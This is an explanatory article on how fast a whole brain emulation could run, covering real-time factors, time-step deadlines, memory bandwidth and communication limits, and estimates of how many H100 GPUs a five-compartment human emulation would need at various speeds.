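# How fast a whole brain emulation could run, and what hardware each speed requires

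## What does it mean for an emulation to run fast or slow?

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer model that works enough like the brain to behave as the original would. The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulated person an "em". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the outputs of the thing it models, while an emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Nobody has built even a minimal emulation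 of a human brain, which by their criteria would have to cover nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections and resolve time finely enough to capture single nerve impulses.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Neurons are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, that determines how strongly an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. The simplest widely used model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks one voltage. Incoming spikes move the voltage, which meanwhile leaks back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. More detailed models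 add ion channels and the branching shape of the cell, and require more computation.

A computer usually advances such a model in time steps, typically of 0.1 millisecond of biological time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that the machine repeats. Each processor updates its own neurons, records which of them have spiked, and exchanges buffers of those spikes with the other processors. It then looks up the synapses that each spike reaches and adds their weights to the input of the receiving neurons at the moment when the spike is due to arrive. Because spikes take time to travel, processors can work independently between exchanges for as long as the shortest travel time in the model, called the minimum delay. This simulation is clock-driven, meaning that every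 neuron is updated at every step. Many programs use an event-driven method for the synapses, processing one only when a spike arrives.

### Two clocks

The machine that runs the model takes time of its own, and this is where speed comes in. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, use the standard pair of terms. Model time is the span of biological time that the model covers. Wall-clock time is what passes in the machine hall until the run completes. Wall-clock time divided by model time gives the real-time factor, and the inverse of that is the speedup:

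$$\text{real-time factor} = \frac{T_{\text{wall}}}{T_{\text{model}}}, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

Suppose a computer takes 5 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of model time. The real-time factor is 5/10 = 0.5 and the speedup is 10/5 = 2×. An emulation on that machine would live through two days for each calendar day.

| Speedup | Real-time factor | Wall-clock time for one day of model time | Wall-clock time available per 0.1 ms step |
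|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01× | 100 | 100 days | 10 milliseconds |
| 1× | 1 | 1 day | 100 microseconds |
| 2× | 0.5 | 12 hours | 50 microseconds |
| 100× | 0.01 | 14.4 minutes | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000× | 0.001 | 86.4 seconds | 0.1 microsecond |

Schons mentions a crude network that had as many neurons as a human brain and ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed. Schöfmann and colleagues ran a model of a patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, at 22.7 times real-time speed.

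The terms for speed can be misleading. Kurth and colleagues, like some others in the field, call a run that is faster than real time "sub-realtime" because its real-time factor, wall-clock time divided by biological time, is below 1. A newcomer would naturally take the word to mean slower than real time. Other papers invert the ratio. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014), for example, uses an "acceleration factor", which is biological time divided by wall-clock time.

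An emulation's measured speed also depends on whether the timing includes overhead, such as building the network. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) applies the real-time factor only to the simulation loop and times network construction separately. Overhead hardly matters for a long run, but it can take up most of the total time when there are many short ones. The 2014 experiments used a chip called Spikey, whose electronic neurons run about 10,000 times faster than biological ones. The experiments covered more than 100 days of biological time in less than 15 minutes of chip time. Preparing the network description for the hardware and moving data in and out cut the overall speedup to roughly 50×, at which 100 days of biological time takes two days to run.

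### Why the speed is free to vary

The model does not specify how long a step takes to compute. The state of the network after step 1,000 depends on its state after step 999 and any input that arrived in between, not on whether the processor took a microsecond or a week to compute the step. The way the machine organises its work need not affect the result either. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a model of a fruit fly's wiring, with 166,700 neurons, on a single reprogrammable chip. It compares two ways of queuing the spikes for delivery, and on the inputs tested, both produced the same final state, bit for bit.

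The equations show the same thing. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with voltage $V$, capacitance $C$, leak conductance $g$ and input current $I$, the rule between spikes is

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I(t)$$

where $t$ is model time. Now run the model at speedup $S$, so that wall-clock time is $\tau = t/S$. Substituting gives

$$\frac{C}{S}\,\frac{dV}{d\tau} = -g\,(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I(S\tau)$$

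This is the same equation with a smaller capacitance and an input that arrives $S$ times faster. The voltage goes through the same values in the same order.

On a digital computer that substitution is just bookkeeping, but some engineers build it in silicon. Spikey contains physical circuits that behave like neurons, with a real capacitor standing in for the cell membrane. *Six networks on a universal neuromorphic computing substrate* (2012) explains that its designers got their factor of 10,000 by shrinking the components, which shortens their time constants. A membrane that takes 10 milliseconds to settle in the brain takes about 1 microsecond on such a chip. The paper still gives all its parameters in biological units, since those are the units in which the model makes sense. (Analogue circuits are noisy and no two are quite alike, so here "the same activity" holds only approximately.)

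The argument holds only if everything scales together. If the neurons ran 10,000 times faster while spikes still took a millisecond of wall-clock time to travel between them, each spike would take 10 seconds of model time to arrive, and the network would behave very differently. The input term $I(S\tau)$ must scale too. If an em's surroundings are also simulated, its operators can speed up, slow down or pause the whole simulation, and the change would be undetectable from inside.

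Writers on emulation usually treat model time as the time the em experiences, and on that view a fast em would not notice its own speed. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, makes the related point that time would seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a digital mind that runs at a high clock speed and perceives the world as it normally does. He also argues that it is far from clear what subjective duration consists in, or whether it is what makes a long pain worse than a short one. Equating subjective duration with model time is therefore a convenient assumption that is good enough for questions about hardware but doesn't settle questions about welfare.

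### Contact with a world that keeps its own pace

An emulation's speed affects its activity once it interacts with anything outside the computer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the physical world through a video camera. The world would seem to it a thousand times slower. A cup that falls from a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like nearly seven minutes to the upload. The equations still hold, but the input differs from what the original brain would have received, so the activity differs too.

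Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, contrasts the classical picture of digital computing with how brains work. In the classical picture, a machine takes an input, processes it without further contact with its environment, and returns an output. Brains mostly receive input and produce action continuously. An emulation is a classical computation that has to stand in for a system that works in this continuous way.

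In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) put a very small brain circuit, a simplified version of the network bees use to find their way home, onto an analogue chip that runs 1,000 times faster than biology. A 200-second flight out from the nest and back took 200 milliseconds. A real bee's body would have been too slow for a brain running at that speed, so they simulated the body and its surroundings on a digital processor on the same chip, sped up by the same factor.

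In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson lists reasons why a particular speed might suit a human em's job. Bodies have natural resonance periods, which are a fraction of a second for the small movable parts of a human body. A brain that reacts much faster than its body can move gains little. Ems that often talk to ordinary humans would do best at near-human speed. Neither reason would apply to an em that has no physical body and doesn't talk to ordinary humans.

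### Average and strict real time

"Real time" can mean two things. *Real-time cortical simulations* (Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues, 2018) calls a run "soft" real-time if its total wall-clock time is no greater than the time it simulates. One of the paper's networks, with 20,480 neurons, met this requirement by simulating 10 seconds of activity in 9.15 seconds. The paper adds that a robot also needs "hard" real time, which means that each step of its exchange with the world, lasting a few tens of milliseconds at most, has to finish on time.

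An emulation can run faster than real time on average and still complete some steps late. Suppose one second of model time is divided into 10,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and 9,990 of them take 0.05 milliseconds each to compute while the other ten take 20 milliseconds each. The total is about 0.7 seconds, which is faster than real time, but a body controlled by the emulation would have to wait 20 milliseconds for its next command ten times in that second.

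Steps can be expected to take uneven amounts of computing time, because the work in each depends on how many neurons fire. In *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026), the computing time per step rose in proportion to the number of spikes, though the network had only 500 neurons and stayed well within its 1-millisecond deadline. FPGAFly's evaluation includes the longest processing time and the share of deadlines missed, which a robot's designer would want to know. *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping* (2026) notes that common simulation programs such as Brian 2 and PyNN, which were written for scientific work, have no way to bound the worst-case delay of a spike.

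Strict deadlines can arise at any speed when one part of the system cannot pause for another. A simulated body on an ordinary computer can pause until the brain model catches up. The bee's analogue neurons could not pause, so the processor simulating its body had to be ready to send a spike every 10 microseconds. A full update of the body took longer than that, so Schreiber and colleagues split it into three pieces that fit between the spikes.

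### Speed and throughput

A computer centre with ten times the hardware might run one emulation ten times faster, or ten emulations at the original speed. Both yield ten days of model time per calendar day, so they have the same throughput, which is the total amount of thinking that all the minds do. Only the first increases speed, which is how quickly one mind gets through its thoughts. Ten emulations at the original speed can read ten books in the time one takes to read one, but they can't finish a proof ten times sooner if every line depends on the line before.

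The bee experiment happens to put numbers on the difference. Schreiber and colleagues improved their network by artificial evolution, through 320 generations of 15 bees, each of which made one 200-second flight. One after another in real time, the flights would take more than 11 days. With 15 real-time machines side by side, a whole generation could fly at once, and the total would fall to 17.8 hours. There it would stick, however many machines one added, since each generation descends from the last. The accelerated chip did all of it in 32 minutes, flying the bees one at a time. (The flights themselves account for only 16 of those minutes. The rest was overhead, so the effective speedup was closer to 500× than to 1,000×.)

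### Latency and bandwidth

A similar distinction applies to moving data inside the machine. Bandwidth is how much data a connection carries per second, and latency is how long even a tiny message takes to arrive. Laying a second cable beside the first doubles the bandwidth but does not reduce the latency.

The faster an em runs, the longer any given delay lasts in model time. A 50-millisecond network delay is barely noticeable at 1×, but at 1,000× it lasts 50 seconds. Hanson therefore expects that, for any distance between two ems, conversation becomes awkward above some speed. The same problem arises on a smaller scale between the processors that run a single em. According to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, at N times real time, all the computation and communication for a 0.1-millisecond step has to fit into 100/N microseconds. A message that takes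 1 microsecond uses a hundredth of that time at 1× and all of it at 100×.

Waiting for data to move between processors can slow a simulation even when there is very little data. Simula and colleagues simulated 20,480 neurons that each fired about 3.2 times a second, and each spike took 12 bytes to describe. The network therefore produced about 65 spikes, or less than 800 bytes, per simulated millisecond, before the program copied them to each processor that needed them. Commercial networks have more than enough bandwidth for this, but Simula and colleagues found that they handle large numbers of very small messages poorly, and this simulation had to exchange spikes a thousand times per simulated second.

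## What must the hardware do at real time, and what changes at other speeds?

To run in real time, the machine must compute each step within 100 microseconds for the brain's 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 2,000 per neuron. The amount of arithmetic per step depends on the equations used to model them. In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computation needed for two versions. The less demanding one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five connected compartments and solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in each. These equations describe how ion channels open and close to produce a spike. The second version's synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which recent use temporarily strengthens or weakens a synapse.

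Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs, and every figure in the budget depends on it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of spiking neurons to 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cells' metabolism.

The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* works out what machine could run the five-compartment version. Its author, djbinder, appears to be Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, because the forum biography matches the one on Binder's AI Frontiers page. Binder writes that the ideas are his but that the appendices, which contain the hardware arithmetic, are "mostly Claude-written" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model). That makes the arithmetic worth redoing, and most of it holds up, though a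 few steps do not.

### Updating everything at every step

In a clock-driven simulation, each neuron costs about 345 operations per step and each synapse about 8. An operation here is one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers count in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. With 10,000 steps to a second of model time, the totals at 1× are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{neurons:}\quad & 8.6\times10^{10} \times 345 \times 10^{4} \approx 3.0\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}\\
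\text{synapses:}\quad & 1.7\times10^{14} \times 8 \times 10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}
\end{aligned}
$$

The synapses account for 98% of the work, so the whole budget also rounds to 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Binder measures machines in H100s, Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) built for AI. Each can do about 67 trillion general-purpose operations per second, so real-time emulation would need about 209,000 of them for the arithmetic alone. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the budget with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, whose theoretical peak is above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But most of that peak comes from tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, and Binder objects that a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for tensor cores to help. Without them, 100,000 H100s can do about 0.7×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 1.3×10¹⁹ if they store each number in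 16 bits instead of 32. Even at the higher rate, Colossus would fall just short of real time if arithmetic were the only obstacle.

Moving the data is a far worse problem. Each synapse in this model takes up 16 bytes, so together they fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The processors have to read all of it 10,000 times per second:

$$
1.7\times10^{14} \times 16\ \text{bytes} \times 10^{4}\ \text{per second} \approx 2.7\times10^{19}\ \text{bytes per second}
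$$

The processors would have to read 27 exabytes per second from memory, not counting the data they write back. One H100 can read its memory at about 3 terabytes per second, so this would take about 9 million H100s.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and takes about 27 milliseconds to read all of it. Running in real time allows only 0.1 milliseconds for each step. About 34,000 H100s have enough memory to hold the synapses, but if they had to read all their memory at every step, the emulation would run at about 1/270 of real-time speed.

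Binder estimates that a clock-driven emulation would need 400,000 to 1,000,000 H100s, assuming that processors can reuse some data while it is still nearby. The only saving he calculates is tenfold, which gives 900,000 H100s, so he shows no calculation for the lower end of the range.

### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Almost all of that reading is wasted, because neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire only one to five times per second on average. At one spike per second, a synapse receives a spike in one step out of 10,000.

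An event-driven simulation avoids the waste because the state of a Tsodyks–Markram synapse changes in a simple way between spikes. The synapse has three variables, and each of them drifts exponentially back towards a resting value. If $x$ is one of them, $x_\infty$ its resting value and $\tau$ the time constant of the drift, then after a gap of length $\Delta t$

$$
x(t+\Delta t) = x_\infty + \bigl(x(t) - x_\infty\bigr)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau}
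$$

The program can update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating its new state in one step. Binder's appendix estimates that each update takes 90 to 100 operations. About 75 of these calculate the three exponentials, and the rest apply the spike, pass current to the receiving neuron and do bookkeeping. A synapse that receives one spike per second therefore needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000.

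The saving for the whole brain is much smaller than that factor of 800:

$$
\underbrace{1.7\times10^{14}\times 1 \times 100}_{\text{synapses: } 1.7\times10^{16}} \;+\; \underbrace{3.0\times10^{17}}_{\text{neurons}} \;\approx\; 3.2\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}
$$

The neurons still need an update at every step, because their ion channels keep changing whether or not a spike arrives. They account for 2% of the arithmetic when the synapses are clock-driven and about 95% when the synapses are event-driven. Switching to event-driven synapses cuts total arithmetic by a factor of 44, and the factor would be only 47 if the synapses needed no arithmetic. For a human brain with this much arithmetic per neuron, event-driven synapses therefore cannot save the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect even when the neurons stay clock-driven.

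Memory traffic falls further. Each synapse takes 32 bytes, including the extra data that learning requires, so reading it and writing it back moves 64 bytes. At one spike per second, 170 trillion synapses move about 11 petabytes per second, which is within Binder's range of 10 to 15. The clock-driven version moved 27,000 petabytes per second.

Real machines would lose part of these savings. Each time a neuron fires, the machine must fetch data for its 2,000 or so outgoing synapses from scattered places in memory, which GPUs do slowly. Binder cites the simulator Brian2CUDA, whose advantage from running on a GPU was about three times smaller with event-driven synapses. Sending spikes between tens of thousands of GPUs might reduce the saving by another factor of two to five, though he found no benchmark at that scale. He estimates an overall saving of 10 to 50 times. The top of that range looks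 too high, since the calculated saving is only 44 times before any losses.

### Why memory capacity decides how many chips are needed

With event-driven synapses, a few thousand H100s could in principle do the arithmetic, but they would not have enough memory to store the brain's state. A synapse takes up the same number of bytes however rarely it receives a spike, and the machine must be able to access it within a fraction of a time step because a spike could arrive at any time. Binder therefore calculates the number of chips by dividing the total stored state by 80 gigabytes, the memory of one H100.

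The size of the state depends partly on whether the emulation can learn. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synaptic strength that underlie memory, so their emulated person could not form new memories. Binder includes it, so each synapse must also store traces of its recent spikes, a calcium level and markers for changes that are becoming permanent. This doubles the storage per synapse from 16 bytes to 32. Storing most of the numbers in 16 bits recovers some of the space, and deleting weak synapses (pruning) would recover more.

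| Assumptions | Stored state | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term plasticity, 32-bit numbers | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| Plasticity, 32-bit numbers | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| Plasticity at 32 bits, most other numbers at 16 | 4.5 petabytes | 56,000 |
| Plasticity, most numbers at 16 bits | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| The same, with moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 |
| The same, with aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |

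Binder rounds the last three rows to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 "H100-equivalents", which is his range for a human emulation at real time. Here an H100-equivalent means 80 gigabytes of fast memory, although the term usually refers to computing power. A chip with twice the memory would therefore halve the count even if it computed no faster.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

Pruning, or deleting weak synapses, affects the chip count most. For an emulation that can learn, every figure below about 40,000 chips depends on it. Synaptic strengths are very unequal, with many weak synapses and a few strong ones, so the weakest 50–90% may contribute little. Removing them would reduce the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. Binder admits that nobody has validated this in a biophysical brain simulation. Pruning could also interfere with learning, because a weak synapse can grow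 stronger as a person learns but a deleted one can't, unless the emulation also has rules for growing new synapses.

The number of synapses matters just as much, because storage and synaptic traffic are both proportional to it. Binder's count of 170 trillion has less support than a figure given to two significant digits should have. Zanichelli and colleagues give a neuron count for humans on their report's website but list the synapse count as still to be determined. However, their published totals for a human-scale simulation, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, agree with the figures Binder took from their data files.

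The firing rate has no effect on the stored state and little on the arithmetic. Going from one spike per second to three raises the total only from 3.2×10¹⁷ to 3.5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because neurons account for most of it, but triples memory traffic. Binder seems to underestimate how many chips this traffic requires. He says that event-driven traffic needs far fewer chips than storage does, but also that scattered reads would use only 10–30% of a chip's peak bandwidth. At that efficiency, the 11 petabytes per second needed at one spike per second would take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, about as many as storage requires. At three spikes per second, the traffic would take 36,000 to 109,000, and bandwidth may again determine the size of the machine.

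The traffic figure also covers only the synapses. In the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations each compartment has four variables, a voltage and three that describe the ion channels, so a five-compartment neuron has twenty. If each variable takes two bytes, reading every neuron at every step moves 34 petabytes per second, three times the synaptic traffic, and writing the results back doubles that. Software can reduce this traffic by advancing a neuron through several steps before writing its data back to memory, for as long as the model's minimum delay allows. A minimum delay of 1 millisecond would allow ten steps at a time, which would bring the neurons' traffic below that of the synapses, but a delay of one step would allow no reduction.

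Plasticity could cause similar trouble. Most learning rules add little work, because they act when spikes arrive or can run once a second or less, but a rule that continuously tracks the calcium level in each synapse could add much more. Binder proposes updating that level 100 times per second instead of 10,000. Even at that rate, reading and rewriting one four-byte number for each of 170 trillion synapses would move 136 petabytes per second, slightly more than 44,000 H100s can deliver at their peak. The program could avoid these frequent updates if the calcium level, like the synapse's other variables, followed a formula that could be applied after any gap between spikes.

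The appendix estimates that arithmetic would need about 5,000 H100s, with plasticity and the middle value for event-driven savings. This estimate counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the operations and then by dividing by the H100's faster 16-bit rate. The correct figure is about 9,000, but the error is harmless because storage needs many more chips than that.

So tens of thousands of H100s is a reasonable estimate for a five-compartment emulation at real time. The low estimate of 10,000 is much more speculative than the high estimate of 40,000, and the actual number could exceed 40,000.

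### What changes with speed

At speedup $s$, the machine has to get through everything that happens in $s$ seconds of model time during each second of wall-clock time. If $C_1$, $B_1$ and $R_1$ are the operations, bytes of memory traffic and spikes per second at real time, and $M_1$ is the stored state, then

$$
C = s\,C_1, \qquad B = s\,B_1, \qquad R = s\,R_1, \qquad t_{\text{step}} = \frac{100\ \text{microseconds}}{s}, \qquad M = M_1
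$$

The amount of stored state doesn't depend on $s$, because running the emulation faster adds no synapses. The table applies these rules to the event-driven budget, assuming one spike per neuron per second of model time and no pruning.

| Speedup | Operations per second | Synaptic memory traffic per second | Spikes per second | Time per step | Stored state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01× | 3.2×10¹⁵ | 0.11 petabytes | 860 million | 10 milliseconds | 3.5 petabytes |
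| 1× | 3.2×10¹⁷ | 11 petabytes | 86 billion | 100 microseconds | 3.5 petabytes |
| 5× | 1.6×10¹⁸ | 54 petabytes | 430 billion | 20 microseconds | 3.5 petabytes |
| 100× | 3.2×10¹⁹ | 1,100 petabytes | 8.6 trillion | 1 microsecond | 3.5 petabytes |
| 1,000× | 3.2×10²⁰ | 11,000 petabytes | 86 trillion | 0.1 microseconds | 3.5 petabytes |

A clock-driven emulation scales in the same way, but its traffic is already 27,000 petabytes per second at 1×, more than the event-driven version needs at 1,000×.

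Slowing an emulation down reduces the computation it must do per second, but not the amount of memory it needs. At 0.01×, about 50 H100s could do the arithmetic and a few hundred could handle the scattered reads. But the synapses still take up 3.5 petabytes, so keeping them in the same kind of memory would still require 44,000 chips, nearly all of them idle. The synapses could instead be stored in slower, more compact memory than the kind attached to a GPU, because at 0.01× each one receives a spike only about once every 100 seconds of wall-clock time.

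Spare capacity lets the emulation run somewhat faster than real time before it needs more chips. The 44,000 H100s that hold the unpruned state have a combined peak bandwidth of about 130 petabytes per second. If scattered reads achieve 10–30% of that, the chips can keep up with the synaptic traffic at up to 1.2× to 3.6× real time. This is lower than the 5× that Binder allows based on the time needed to update the neurons. Pruning doesn't change the range, because it cuts the traffic and the number of chips by the same proportion.

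Beyond that point, running faster requires more chips to supply the bandwidth. At 100× real time, and at the better end of that efficiency range, the synaptic traffic would occupy about 1.2 million H100s, each using less than 3 of its 80 gigabytes of memory.

Traffic between chips also grows with speed. At real time the brain produces 86 billion spikes per second. If each takes 12 bytes to describe, as in the simulations by Simula and colleagues, that is about a terabyte per second, a small amount for a machine of this size. But a neuron's 2,000 target synapses could lie on nearly as many chips, each of which needs a copy of the spike. In the worst case the machine sends 2 petabytes per second at 1×, and 200 at 100×. Placing densely interconnected neurons on the same chip would reduce the copying, though it is hard to say by how much without a map of the connections.

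### The memory wall

Computer hardware has been getting better at arithmetic much faster than at moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak computing speed has grown about 3× every two years over recent decades. Memory bandwidth has grown about 1.6× in the same interval, and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4×. Over ten years, these rates compound to 243× for arithmetic, 10× for memory bandwidth and 5× for the links. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

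Memory bandwidth limits brain simulation more than arithmetic speed does. An H100 can perform about 22 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An event-driven synapse update performs about 100 operations on 64 bytes, or 1.6 per byte, and a clock-driven update performs half an operation per byte. During synapse updates, the chip therefore spends more than 90% of its time waiting for data. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would spend even more of its time waiting.

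How closely a model approaches this limit depends on its equations. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) analysed the performance of several kinds of brain-tissue simulation. The way a model represents synapses had the most effect on whether it saturated memory bandwidth, more than how much of the neuron's branching shape it included. A model can represent a synapse as a fixed injection of current or as a change in the membrane's conductance, whose effect then depends on the neuron's voltage. In every kind of model, memory bandwidth and network latency became severe bottlenecks as the number of neurons grew.

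Large models are also limited by the memory wall, but adding chips gets around it because each chip adds its own memory bandwidth. If a brain model becomes ten times larger and runs on ten times as many chips, each chip still holds the same number of synapses, reads them as often, and has the same 100 microseconds per step, but more spikes have to cross between chips.

A tenfold speedup is harder to achieve. If the number of chips stays the same, each one has to read ten times as much data per second, which requires higher memory bandwidth. At the growth rates above, a hundredfold increase in arithmetic per chip takes a little over 8 years. The same increase takes about 20 years for memory bandwidth and 27 for the links between chips.

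A commenter in the forum thread *Joe Carlsmith with a really detailed report on computational upper bounds* notes that a human-sized brain at 1× and a hamster's brain at 1,000× appear to need similar numbers of operations per second but are very different computations. Suppose that the hamster's brain is a thousandth of the size of the human one and otherwise alike. Its synapses fit on 44 H100s, while the human brain's need 44,000. Both emulations produce 11 petabytes of synaptic traffic per second. The chips that store the human brain's synapses may also be able to carry its traffic. The hamster emulation needs at least 12,000 chips to carry its traffic, and uses less than half a percent of each chip's memory.

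Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed, and that does hurt large models. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024. Peak computing speed rose about 42,400-fold between the two, but memory rose only 540-fold. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would still be enough to hold the unpruned 3.5-petabyte brain, so a machine that can store a human emulation already exists, although nobody has yet built such an emulation.

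Network delay would also be a problem for the fast hamster emulation, and extra chips would not solve it. Its 12,000 processors would have to exchange spikes within steps of 0.1 microseconds, so a message that takes one microsecond to cross the network would arrive ten steps late.

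## Why does adding processors stop making one emulation faster?

The fast hamster emulation had plenty of chips, but its messages still arrived too late. Any emulation runs into this problem if its operators keep adding processors. Each new processor takes over some of the neurons, so every processor finishes its part of a step sooner. But a message between two processors takes as long as before, so it takes up a growing share of the step.

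In strong scaling, the model stays the same size while the machine grows, and in weak scaling, both grow together. Albers, Pronold and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* that strong scaling is the more relevant test for finding the shortest possible run time, partly because enlarging a network changes its activity.

### One simulation cycle

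The simulation program NEST runs the cycle set out earlier, in which the processors deliver spikes to synapses, update their neurons, collect the new spikes and exchange them (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026, *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*). No processor can begin the next cycle until all of them have finished the exchange.

The length of a cycle depends on the shortest connection delay in the model. Suppose no spike reaches another neuron in less than 1 millisecond, and every processor has received all the spikes fired before model time 50 milliseconds. A neuron on another processor may fire at 50.3 milliseconds, but its spike cannot affect other neurons until 51.3. Every processor can therefore calculate as far as 51 milliseconds without receiving any more spikes. If it went further, it might miss a spike that should have changed the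 result. So the processors have to exchange spikes once per minimum delay, which here is every ten steps of 0.1 millisecond. If the shortest delay is only 0.1 millisecond, they have to exchange spikes at every step.

### A ceiling on speed

Let $W$ be the number of operations needed to advance the model by one minimum delay $d_{\min}$. If $P$ processors each perform $r$ operations per second, and an exchange takes $T_{\text{comm}}$, then

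$$
T_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{W}{P\,r} + T_{\text{comm}}, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{d_{\min}}{T_{\text{cycle}}} < \frac{d_{\min}}{T_{\text{comm}}}
$$

Adding processors shrinks the first term of the cycle time and leaves the second alone. Even with unlimited processors, the speedup cannot exceed the minimum delay divided by the communication time:

| Minimum delay | Ceiling if an exchange takes 1 µs | Ceiling if an exchange takes 5 µs |
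|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millisecond | 100× | 20× |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000× | 200× |

Adding processors loses most of its benefit well before the emulation reaches its top speed. When the processors spend as long communicating as computing, the emulation runs at half its top speed. Doubling the number of processors then makes it only a third faster, and doubling again adds another fifth. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how fast the whole job can run. Engineers can hide some of the communication time by sending messages while the processors compute, but this doesn't raise the top speed, because a spike still has to arrive within one minimum delay of being fired.

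### Where the limit of 5× comes from

Binder estimates that an emulation could run at up to about 5× real time. He starts from 20,000 H100s, the middle of his range, so that each GPU holds 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron needs 345 operations per step, and an H100 can perform about 130 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

$$
\frac{4.3\times10^{6} \times 345}{1.3\times10^{14}\ \text{per second}} \approx 11\ \text{microseconds}
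$$

At 5×, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for the synapses and the exchange. At 10×, the limit is 10 microseconds, and the neurons alone take longer than that.

For 20,000 GPUs, 5× is if anything optimistic. The calculation uses the chip's peak 16-bit rate. With 32-bit numbers, the neurons alone would take 22 microseconds, which is too long for 5×. The memory traffic calculated earlier is a tighter limit and probably holds such a fleet to between 1.2× and 3.6×.

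But the fleet size is a choice about cost. Binder picked the number of GPUs that could store the synapses and kept to it because, as he says, adding more would change the cost of each emulation. Someone willing to pay could shorten the 11 microseconds by buying more chips. If the GPUs exchange spikes at every step, the formula gives:

| GPUs | Neuron arithmetic per step | Speedup with a 1 µs exchange | Speedup with a 5 µs exchange |
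|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11.4 µs | 8× | 6× |
| 40,000 | 5.7 µs | 15× | 9× |
| 200,000 | 1.1 µs | 47× | 16× |
| 2 million | 0.1 µs | 90× | 20× |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100× | 20× |

These figures leave out memory traffic, which would limit 200,000 GPUs to between 5.5× and 16.5×. But memory traffic is also divided among the chips as more are added, so including it raises the number of chips each speed requires without lowering the maximum speed in the last row.

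Spending more cannot remove the other limit in Binder's essay, which is that a 1-microsecond message between processors fills the whole time step at 100×. This limit assumes that an exchange takes 1 microsecond and that the processors need one at every step.

### What an exchange costs

A single message takes about one microsecond on a current machine. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 1.07 microseconds for one hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer used to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons. A full exchange takes longer, because each process in that simulation had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. That was far too many to contact one by one, so the processes bundled their spikes and sent them through relays. The best arrangement needed up to three hops per spike. Three hops take at least 3.2 microseconds, which would limit an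 emulation that exchanged spikes at every 0.1-millisecond step to about 31× real time.

Higher-bandwidth network links would help little, because the messages are small. The average message in CerebroSim contained 357 bytes, and links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. In *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted the performance of three published brain models on clusters of up to 10,000 processes. For all three, network latency rather than bandwidth always became the main limit on large clusters. Past a certain point, extra hardware brought little benefit and could slow the simulation down.

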